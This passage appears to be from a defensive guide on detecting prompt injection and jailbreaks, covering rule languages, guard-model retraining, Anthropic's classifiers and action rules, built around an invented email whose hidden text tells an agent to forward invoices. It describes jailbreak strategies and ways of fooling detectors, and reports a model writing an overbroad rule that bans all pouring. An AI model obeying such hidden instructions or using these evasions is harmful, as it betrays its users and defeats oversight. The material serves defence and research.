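The most general kind of text rule is a question in ordinary language, such as whether an email tells the assistant to do something its user did not ask for. A language model reads the message and answers the question. The model can recognise an attack that shares no words with earlier ones, and it may be able to tell an attack from an article about attacks.

Rebuff uses a language model to score each prompt from 0 to 1 for signs of injection. With GPT-3.5, the check flagged 91.4% of the attacks in Gakh and Bahsi's test but also 49.9% of the harmless prompts. With GPT-4o, it flagged 86.8% of the attacks and 2.1% of the harmless prompts. Both models are now old, and the difference in their results suggests that newer models would do better.

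A model that scores messages for attacks has to read them, so an attacker can target it too. Some attacks made GPT-3.5 reply with a stock phrase or with Rebuff's own instructions instead of a score. Rebuff's software could not process those replies, so Gakh and Bahsi counted them as detections. They also deliberately evaded the check by adding text that imitated the layout of Rebuff's prompt, which led the model to score a harmless string instead. They recommend removing line breaks and field labels from the message before the model reads it. Such tricks would probably work less often on a stronger model, but they argue that using one would not cure the weakness.

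### Combining conditions in one rule

NOVA, an open-source rule language by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, combines these methods. The project page, *NOVA* (fr0gger), lists three types of condition: keywords (including regular expressions), semantics (similarity to a phrase) and a question for a language model. The final line of a rule joins the conditions, as in YARA.

The threat-intelligence company dogesec reproduces a NOVA rule written for a prompt that asks for a program that receives commands over a network and runs them. Malware often includes such a program.

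| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Keywords | "socket", plus one of "receive_command", "subprocess" or "connection", plus "execute" or "send" |
| Semantics | A similarity of at least 0.2 to one of two descriptions of such a program |
| Language model | A judgement that the prompt asks for such a program |

A prompt must meet the whole keyword requirement and at least one of the other two. The 0.2 threshold is loose. The Docs.rs page for *skill-veil-core 0.2.0*, another program that reads NOVA rules, lists typical thresholds of 0.1 for a broad rule, 0.35 for a balanced one and 0.9 for a strict one.

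dogesec argues that NOVA rules still work when an attacker rewords a prompt. This rule would not if the attacker avoided the word "socket", because the keywords are compulsory. NOVA's own template instead joins the three conditions with "or", so any of them can trigger the rule. That version tolerates rewording, but it also collects the false alarms of all three methods. An analyst gets the benefit of the semantic conditions only by choosing where to put "and" and "or" with care.

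The choice between "or" and "and" also affects how much computation a rule needs. SYARA (Super YARA) is a similar language by Mohamed Nabeel at the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to PyPI's *SYARA (Super YARA)*, it runs string checks first, then similarity, then classifiers and finally language models, and skips any compute-heavy check that could no longer change the result. If "or" joins a string check to a language-model check, an attack that matches the string never reaches the model, but most traffic is harmless and nearly all of that fails the string check and goes on to the model. Joining them with "and" stops nearly all of the harmless traffic at the string check.

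Running a cheap check before the language model can greatly reduce costs. *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* (Nabeel, 2026) reports a 98.2% lower cost than using a language model alone on a batch of 10,000 web addresses. Meta (2026) describes a similar arrangement for classifying private data, in which rules settle about 85% of cases and a language model handles the rest at roughly 400 times the cost per case. If a rule check costs one unit, the average case costs about 61 units instead of 400. For attack detection, though, the saving is worthwhile only if the cheap check rarely discards an attack.

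### A rule for the invoice email

Three drafts of a rule to match the hidden text in the invented invoice email show the trade-offs. The tests use four hostile and four harmless emails, and the table lists only the key words from each.

The first draft looks for the hidden passage word for word. The second flags any email that contains "finished", "complete" or "invoices". The third draft, in simplified notation, is:

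```
claim   = /\b(summary|task|request) is (finished|complete|done)\b/
command = /\b(forward|send|share|delete)\b/
flag if one hidden passage contains both claim and command
```

| Email | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile:** the original, with "summary is finished" and "forward the invoices" | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| **Hostile:** hidden text with "summary is complete" and "send the invoices" | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
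| **Hostile:** hidden text with "summary is finished" and "delete the account" | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| **Hostile:** hidden text with "nothing left to summarise" and "pass the bills along" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Harmless:** a customer asks the company to "forward the invoices" to an accountant | Passed | Flagged | Passed |
| **Harmless:** a colleague writes "the summary is finished, I will send it tomorrow" | Passed | Flagged | Passed |
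| **Harmless:** a shop's newsletter has the hidden preview text "your order is complete" | Passed | Flagged | Passed |
| **Harmless:** a security article visibly quotes the original attack in full | Flagged | Flagged | Passed |

The first draft is too narrow, and it still flags the security article. The second and third drafts catch the same three of the four attacks, but the second also flags every harmless email, while the third flags none. These eight emails are illustrations, so the results don't measure how often the rule would err on a real mailbox.

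The third draft does not flag the security article because it checks only hidden text. The idea comes from an example rule for web pages in SYARA's documentation, which requires a hidden element for the same reason. That rule allows the suspicious phrase to be outside the hidden element, so it would match a newsletter with hidden preview text and a visible quotation of an attack. The third draft avoids this by requiring the claim and the command to be in the same hidden passage.

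The example has another fault. As printed by PyPI, its pattern for hidden text requires a letter, digit or underscore directly after the closing quotation mark of a style setting. Web pages normally have a space or a closing bracket there, so the pattern would miss nearly all hidden text. One test on an ordinary page with hidden text would reveal the mistake. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 detection rules, requires such tests. According to Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, every rule must include at least one text it should flag and one it should not, and a rule marked stable needs five of each.

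To catch the reworded attack, the analyst could add a question for a language model to answer about hidden passages only, which would keep the cost down. This would still miss instructions placed in plain view, because the third draft covers only hidden text. Dropping the hidden-text requirement would flag the colleague and the security article again, so visible attacks need a different detector, such as the check on outgoing invoices.

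### Sharing rules between organisations

Security teams have long exchanged indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and file fingerprints that an attacker used. Roccia proposed sharing prompts in the same way, as "indicators of prompt compromise". Anvilogic quotes a definition of the term as patterns in prompts that suggest someone is exploiting or misusing a model. Roccia's four categories are prompt manipulation, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs.

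Roccia made the case in SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a response to an Anthropic report on criminal uses of its Claude models. The report described the operations but not the prompts, so Roccia guessed the prompts with help from AI models and wrote NOVA rules to match the guesses. Nobody could check such rules against the real prompts, but a red team that shares a rule can check it against its own recorded attack.

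Many security products exchange indicators in STIX, a standard format for threat intelligence. dogesec first proposed storing a hostile prompt as a new type of STIX object, alongside a pattern that matched its exact text. In a follow-up article, dogesec accepted that trivial rewording would defeat the pattern and replaced it with a complete NOVA rule. The receiving organisation can run the rule in its own NOVA software, and links in the STIX record connect the rule to the original prompt, the prompt's author and any related malware.

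Shared rules, including faulty ones, can spread quickly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, updates its copy of Agent Threat Rules every week, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. An attacker can also download public rules and reword an attack until no rule matches it, so an organisation may prefer to share its most specific rules only with partners it trusts.

### How well the tools detect attacks

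The test by Gakh and Bahsi covered 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The attacks used five techniques, alone or in combination, in eleven groups of 1,000. Each attack was an attempt to extract the system prompt and had already worked on an assistant running on GPT-3.5.

| Tool | Checks used | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Trained classifier | 99.9% | 12.7% |
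| Rebuff | Word matching, stored attacks, GPT-4o, canary | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | YARA rules, stored attacks, trained classifier, canary | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Researchers' own combination | Checks from Vigil and Rebuff | 98.1% | 1.6% |

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same classifier, but LLM Guard fixes its threshold at 0.92 and Vigil sets it at 0.98. At Vigil's threshold, the classifier alone flagged 98.6% of attacks and 5.0% of harmless prompts. Vigil as a whole caught fewer attacks because, unless a YARA rule or the canary check fired, it raised an alarm only when the classifier flagged a prompt and the prompt also matched a stored attack. Classifiers can recognise some new kinds of attack, but these usually don't match anything in the store, so requiring both loses much of the classifier's benefit. The researchers' combination raised an alarm if a prompt matched a stored attack, or if the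 classifier and GPT-4o both flagged it.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the tools perform. Gakh and Bahsi chose several thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure the results, and Rebuff's row includes their repairs to its canary check and its handling of unreadable scores. Vigil raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

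More rules do not necessarily solve the problem. Agent Threat Rules relies on regular expressions, and its results in May 2026 varied widely with the test set, according to Socket. The rules caught 98.0% of 650 jailbreaks collected from the internet, but only 38.5% of 3,475 attacks covering the full range in the testing tool Garak. They caught none of the 4,360 attacks in two academic sets, PromptBench and PromptInject, which the project describes as paraphrases that regular expressions cannot catch. Adam Lin, who maintains the rules, told Help Net Security that every rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests. Those tests use wording that the rule's writer thought of, so passing them shows little about how the rule handles other wording.

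The project has also used the rules to find real malware. It scanned 96,096 published agent add-ons and flagged 1.35% of them, and at least 57.7% of those flagged were malicious.

### Signatures of an exploit and of a weakness

Conventional software sometimes allows a much better kind of rule, which detects any attack on a given fault. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a name and overwrites other data when the name is longer. An exploit signature matches bytes from one known attack on this fault, so an attacker can avoid it by changing those bytes. A weakness signature flags every name longer than 64 bytes, so it also catches new attacks. It has no false positives because any name that long triggers the fault.

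Polygraph, a 2005 system by James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song, improved exploit signatures for worms that rewrite themselves as they spread. It looked for several short fragments that every working copy had to contain. In 2006, David Brumley and colleagues instead derived signatures from the flawed program by working out which inputs would reach the fault.

A language model has no equivalent of the 64-byte limit. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no line of code separates the inputs that will mislead it from the rest. The same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next, as the invoice email did. Context also matters, since "forward the invoices" is a normal request from the employee but an attack when it comes from hidden text. Text rules for prompts are therefore closer to exploit signatures, and their success depends on how much of an attack has to stay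 the same.

When a language model writes many versions of a program, a surprising amount can stay the same. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a program that steals data. Each version had four parts, which found files, encrypted them, sent them out and coordinated the process. For half of the versions, the researchers showed the model its earlier designs and told it to do something different. This worked for the encryption parts, and any two of those 100 parts differed in structure by at least 26%.

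The researchers then searched for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or symbols) that could serve as signatures. One n-gram matched all 100 versions of the sending part, and another matched all 100 versions of the coordinating part, whether or not the model was told to vary its designs. The other two parts needed at most three signatures each, even with sequences of ten symbols. The text that stayed constant was mostly what connects the parts, such as file names and the line that declares a function, because the coordinating part has to call the others by the right names or the program will not run.

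Hortea and colleagues chose the signatures from the same programs they used to measure coverage, so the result does not show that the signatures would catch new versions. They excluded sequences made entirely of standard programming vocabulary but report no test on harmless programs. Their own instructions also specified many of the names. An attacker could change the names for each victim or, as the researchers point out, ask for a single program with no separate parts to connect.

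Prompts probably have even fewer fixed parts, because a language model can follow an instruction despite misspellings, synonyms or a change of language, whereas a program fails if a file name is misspelt. Software can still search for wording that a set of attacks shares. *Yara-Gen*, a now-archived project on PyPI, generates YARA rules this way from hostile and harmless samples. But the shared wording may come from one attacker or red-teaming tool, and other attackers may not use it.

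However the attacker words the invoice email, though, the agent still has to make a tool call that sends an invoice outside the company.

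## Training a guard model from a few examples

The third draft of the invoice rule missed the email that said "nothing left to summarise". A guard model might catch such a rewording, but training one usually takes thousands of examples, and a red team may have only one confirmed attack. Proliferation uses a language model to write many variants of that attack, which then serve as training examples for the guard.

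### From one attack to a training set

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, introduced proliferation as a defence against jailbreaks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one or more confirmed attacks that use the same technique.
2. Ask a language model to summarise the technique and then apply it to a different harmful request. Repeat this for many requests.
3. Add about as many harmless prompts.
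4. Train the guard to tell the attacks from the harmless prompts.
5. Reset the guard's threshold so that it refuses no more harmless prompts than before.

The variants keep the exploit and change the payload, so the guard learns the technique and not just one topic. For the invoice email, every variant would claim the summary is finished, but one might ask the agent to delete an account and another to share a customer's address. The harmless examples should include near misses, such as the colleague's message that the summary is finished. Peng and colleagues tested the procedure only on jailbreaks, so using it against instructions hidden in emails is an extrapolation.

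Some of the variants that the language model writes are faulty. In one, it was supposed to write a request for a dangerous device but wrote a request for one that warns the neighbours of an emergency. A guard trained on this variant learns to block a harmless request. Peng and colleagues found many such failures, and the size of their training set suggests that they did not remove the faulty variants. It is better to check the variants before training the guard.

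The operator needs to reset the threshold because training on attacks can also raise the guard's scores for harmless prompts. Suppose the old guard blocked 30 of 10,000 harmless prompts. The operator runs the new guard on the same prompts and sets the threshold just below the 30th-highest score, so that it again blocks 30. These prompts should not come from the training set, because the guard has already learned to score those low. Peng and colleagues used the training set, which may be one reason refusals of other harmless prompts rose slightly.

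### The Rapid Response experiment

The experiment simulated an operator who sees a few successful jailbreaks and has to block the next ones. It used six published strategies. For each, the researchers tested the defences on new attacks of the same kind and on a variant that the defences had not seen:

| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewords the request until the target complies | Adds translation, misspellings and random characters |
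| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside a task such as completing code | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

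The attacks targeted three models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In front of each stood Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta that reads the user's prompt. For each strategy, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B make 1,000 attempts at a variant. They gave the results to five defences:

| Defence | How it uses the attacks and variants | Result |
|---|---|---|
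| Regular expressions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes an expression for each one, and any match blocks a prompt | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Guard fine-tuning | Llama Guard 2 trains on them | Best on both, with little increase in refusals |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns from their vectors | Much weaker on unseen variants |
| Few-shot guard | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar ones alongside each prompt | Held up better on unseen variants |
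| Defence prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a reminder that the system adds to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on unseen variants than on familiar attacks |

With one example of each strategy, regular expressions and fine-tuning both cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. Fine-tuning cut it by 99.6%, and also cut the success rate of unseen variants by 93.6%. These percentages are relative to the success rate before the defense was added, so if 500 of 1,000 attempts had worked before, about 2 familiar attacks or 32 unseen variants would still work.

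Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 took one pass through 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts. It used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT requests filtered by its makers for inappropriate content. The researchers used WildChat both to train the guard and to measure refusals, and they suspect that fine-tuning looked good partly because the guard had adapted to that collection. An operator should therefore measure refusals on its own users' requests.

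#### How much the variants helped

Fine-tuning without variants left an average attack success rate of 12% across familiar and unseen attacks. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the original attack until both training sets were the same size, so the comparison fairly tests the effect of variety. The variants also cut attack success rates by about half for regular expressions and the embedding classifier. The defence prompt barely improved, although it had beaten both regular expressions and fine-tuning without variants.

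The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. The models tested ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Switching from the weakest to the strongest reduced the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but some of the smaller upgrades in between increased it.

PIPETTE found no consistent benefit from a larger collection of attacks, but it tested its agents on attacks from outside the collection. Every attack in Rapid Response used one of the six known strategies, though sometimes in altered form, so these gains do not contradict PIPETTE's result.

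#### Written rules or a trained guard

The results favour fine-tuning when attackers are likely to alter an attack. A regular expression that recognises one code is unlikely to match another, whereas a guard may learn to treat coded requests from strangers as suspicious. This advantage is smaller if most attackers copy a published jailbreak. A rule is also easier to correct, since nobody can edit a single mistake out of a guard's parameters. Cisco therefore has good reason to use a written rule until the retrained guard is ready.

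The comparison is somewhat unfair to written rules because a model wrote these automatically, with at most five tries per rule. A skilled analyst might write fewer and broader rules. An attacker's instructions can manipulate the trained guard, as they can Rebuff's language-model check. Llama Guard 2 blocked every many-shot attack until Peng and colleagues added a note to the prompt stating that the prompt was safe.

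### A newer guard in production

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. They used newer models and live customer traffic rather than rerunning the Rapid Response benchmark. Their guard has 1.7 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Llama Guard 2.

Each round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Using several models adds variety and helps when one refuses to write attacks. Another program checks each label and sends faulty examples back. The company then trains a new guard model on this data and the data it kept from all earlier rounds, so that the model still detects old threats.

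The choice of harmless examples gets more attention here than in Rapid Response. For a new jailbreak technique, most of them are ordinary requests written in the same style as the attacks. Sangfor's original guard shows why they are needed. It flagged 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also 67% of harmless ones. After the training round on role-play, it flagged 98% of the harmful prompts and 1.7% of the harmless ones. For a new harmful subject, the harmless examples all concern that subject. For instance, a guard learning to block help with illegal gambling is also trained on requests for material that discourages gambling.

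To reduce the amount of training, the team also drops some of the examples that the current guard already handles well and keeps all the hard ones. In the gambling round, this used 2,740 of the 4,000 examples and worked about as well as using them all. Keeping only the hard examples raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 8.8%.

Ming and colleagues measured each round with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

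F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A score of 100 means no errors. The table follows six threats in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them:

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
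| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For each of the last five threats, the rounds aimed at other threats raised the score by only 3 to 11 points, while the threat's own round added 11 to 74. Retraining therefore protected well against threats that someone had already identified, but did little against new ones. The gains did carry over to outside examples of the three jailbreak techniques, with the final guard scoring between 92 and 97 on attacks that the researchers reproduced from published methods.

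A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. It also can't handle a Crescendo-style attack spread over several turns, because it works only on single requests or single exchanges.

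Ming and colleagues have a person confirm threats instead of letting the rounds start automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an earlier system, adapts automatically when prompts look unlike its training data, but in Ming and colleagues' tests it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, which look like ordinary text. Human confirmation is also a security measure, since *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that hostile attack examples from outside can corrupt the guard that trains on them. A red team's own findings carry less of this risk than reports from strangers, which someone should screen before training.

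### Starting from a written policy

A guard can also learn from a description of what it should block, before anyone has found an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards this way at Anthropic to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry.

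A language model writes requests and replies for every subject on the list. Other programs then translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and a red team's finding can enter the training data at this step. Finally, the team adds ordinary, harmless conversations and trains two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and stops it when the score passes a threshold, so the user does not have to wait for a check on the finished reply.

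Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

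A revised version, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled real conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives.

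The low refusal rate and the 3,000 hours of testing come from different systems, so they should not be combined into one claim. Later results were also weaker. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an eight-question public challenge with another early version. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, taking 50 hours on average.

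### When more examples are not enough

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further red teaming exposed in this design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others had the model reply in coded language, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. The output classifier received only the reply, so it lacked the context needed to identify the chemicals.

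More training examples would not fix the second weakness, because that classifier does not see the prompt, which contains the information it needs. The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

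The final version uses an even cheaper first check, called a linear probe. As the protected model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe turns these into a score:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs roughly 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than even a small separate classifier.

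Training the probe is harder than using it, because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the parts of an exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

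The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
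| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses much less compute. Its improvement in robustness is less certain, because the estimate is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found only one serious vulnerability in the final design. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. The final design's refusal rate comes from a month in shadow mode, in which the classifiers ran on live traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture cannot explain most of the drop.

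A company that rents a model from a provider usually cannot see the model's activations, so it cannot build a probe. It can still put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, and have the second read the prompt and reply together.

### Retraining after a new jailbreak

Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company did not expect them to stop everything. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation as one way to strengthen the classifiers after someone finds a new jailbreak. Anthropic learns of jailbreaks from paid outside researchers, from slower classifiers that review past conversations, and from firms that watch public forums and black markets.

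Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming. It split them by date, trained on variants of the first half and tested on the second. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test than the one in Rapid Response, because people wrote the later attacks without regard to the researchers' categories. The second half probably still contains many techniques from the first, since the same people may have kept working on the same ideas.

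However, the classifier also produced more false positives, blocking 21.5% of a set of harmless but advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected more harmless biology examples to correct this, which fits Sangfor's experience with harmless examples on the same subject as the attacks.

Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, but deploying it could take days. The company's plan allowed 1 to 10 days for an ordinary adjustment and weeks or months for an attack that required a new kind of defence.

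In June 2026, Anthropic had to train a new classifier in response to a single reported bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline and trained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The 99% figure is for the technique the classifier targets, so it is most comparable to the Rapid Response results on familiar attacks, not those on unseen variants.

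The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, partly by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. It calls this a safety margin. To reduce the disruption to users, it sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic can also narrow the margin later, as it did when it updated Fable 5's biology classifiers to flag far fewer harmless requests.

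Some jailbreaks don't justify this much effort. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The Amazon bypass would probably rate low on the first criterion, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

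### When a fast response is enough

Peng and colleagues describe when retraining a guard after an attack can prevent serious misuse. The operator has to learn of a new jailbreak before attackers have used it much. This is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks report them or use methods similar to the attackers'. The operator then has to train, test and release the new guard quickly. The training method also has to cover the changes attackers make next, and attackers who know how the guard learns may design attacks to exploit that.

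The last condition is that no single failure does great harm. Anthropic argued that its case meets this condition because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would be of limited use. The company expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It acknowledged that an attacker might get a usable plan in one short session and carry it out without further help.

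The invoice email does not meet the condition. One successful attack is enough to make the agent send the invoices, and training the guard on that attack the next day cannot get them back. An operator can still use proliferation before release, when the red team has found the attack and it has not harmed any customers. After release, a new technique may succeed before the guard has been trained on any example of it.

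## Writing rules on what an agent does

Every working version of the invoice email ends with the agent sending invoices outside the company, so a rule on that action can stop an attack even if its technique is new.

### Why actions are a steadier target than words

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email it reads. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. The attacker can rewrite the source at will, but the operator decides which tools the agent has and can use ordinary software to inspect each tool call before it runs.

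Hostile text is also getting harder to recognise. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that read like a routine email about a company restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests. Recognising such an email means detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds, and whose employer limits their size because it expects some customers to fool the worker.

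Rules on actions can work very well. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent, which checks every tool call against rules on tool names and arguments, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without an attack, the agent's task completion rate fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. During attacks, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because the agent returned to the user's task after a denied call. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

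These rules help only if the attack needs a forbidden action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) replayed recorded runs with rules about where each tool call's arguments came from. Attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. Of the attacks that still worked, 82% made no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply. The remaining 18% used argument values that were legitimate in themselves.

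### Trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing rules on actions. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is the event that makes the software check the rule, such as the agent being about to transfer money.
- The condition is what must be true for the rule to apply.
- The response is what happens next.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and its response is to ask the user for approval. The agent can therefore send money to the son without asking, but it needs approval to send money to a new colleague who is also called Bob.

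AgentSpec can respond to a broken rule in four ways: stop the run, ask the user, carry out a different action chosen in advance, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it plan again. Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the coding agent took 25 seconds.

In tests on a robot agent, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous action, but completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto objects that can safely get wet, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results don't show how the rules would handle a hazard that nobody had described.

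They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Some of its rules were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples, and others were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

### A rule for the invoice email

The trace in the tester's record supplies most of what the rule needs:

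| Part | In the recorded attack |
|---|---|
| Tool | The mailbox tool, used to send an email |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject, text and attachments |
| Data source | The invoice lookup |
| Recipient | An outside address that appears only in the customer's email |

The simplest rule would hold every email with an invoice attached, but staff send customers their invoices every day. A better rule also considers who receives the email:

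```
trigger    the agent is about to send an email
condition  the agent has looked up an invoice during this run
           and the recipient is not in the staff directory
           and the recipient is not the billing contact
               on every invoice it looked up
           and the employee's request does not give
               the recipient's address
response   hold the email and show the employee
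           its recipient and contents
```

The conditions on the recipient resemble a rule in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) that every recipient must appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. The researchers compile this directory before any attack begins.

Here is how the invoice rule handles four attacks and three legitimate actions:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
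| **Attack:** the original hidden text has the agent forward the invoices | Held |
| **Attack:** the hidden text says "pass the bills along" | Held |
| **Attack:** a fake order from the finance director has the agent paste invoice details into an email to an outside address | Held |
| **Attack:** hidden text has the agent delete the customer's account | Missed |
| **Legitimate:** an employee asks the agent to send a customer a copy of their own invoice | Allowed |
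| **Legitimate:** an employee types an accountant's address and asks the agent to forward the invoices there | Allowed |
| **Legitimate:** an employee asks the agent to check an invoice and then email the courier, without giving the courier's address | Held |

"Pass the bills along" got past all three drafts of the text rule, but the action rule holds the email because it doesn't depend on the wording. Deleting an account uses a different tool, so it needs its own rule. The email to the courier is a false alarm, which the employee can resolve by approving the email.

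#### What the agent does next

Stopping the run would protect the invoices but lose the summary the employee asked for. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* instead describes returning an error with the reason, after which the agent may try another action. In ChatGPT, OpenAI either shows the user the data that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

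Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained a guard model that reviews each planned action and returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" comes with an explanation of the problem, which the agent uses to revise its plan.

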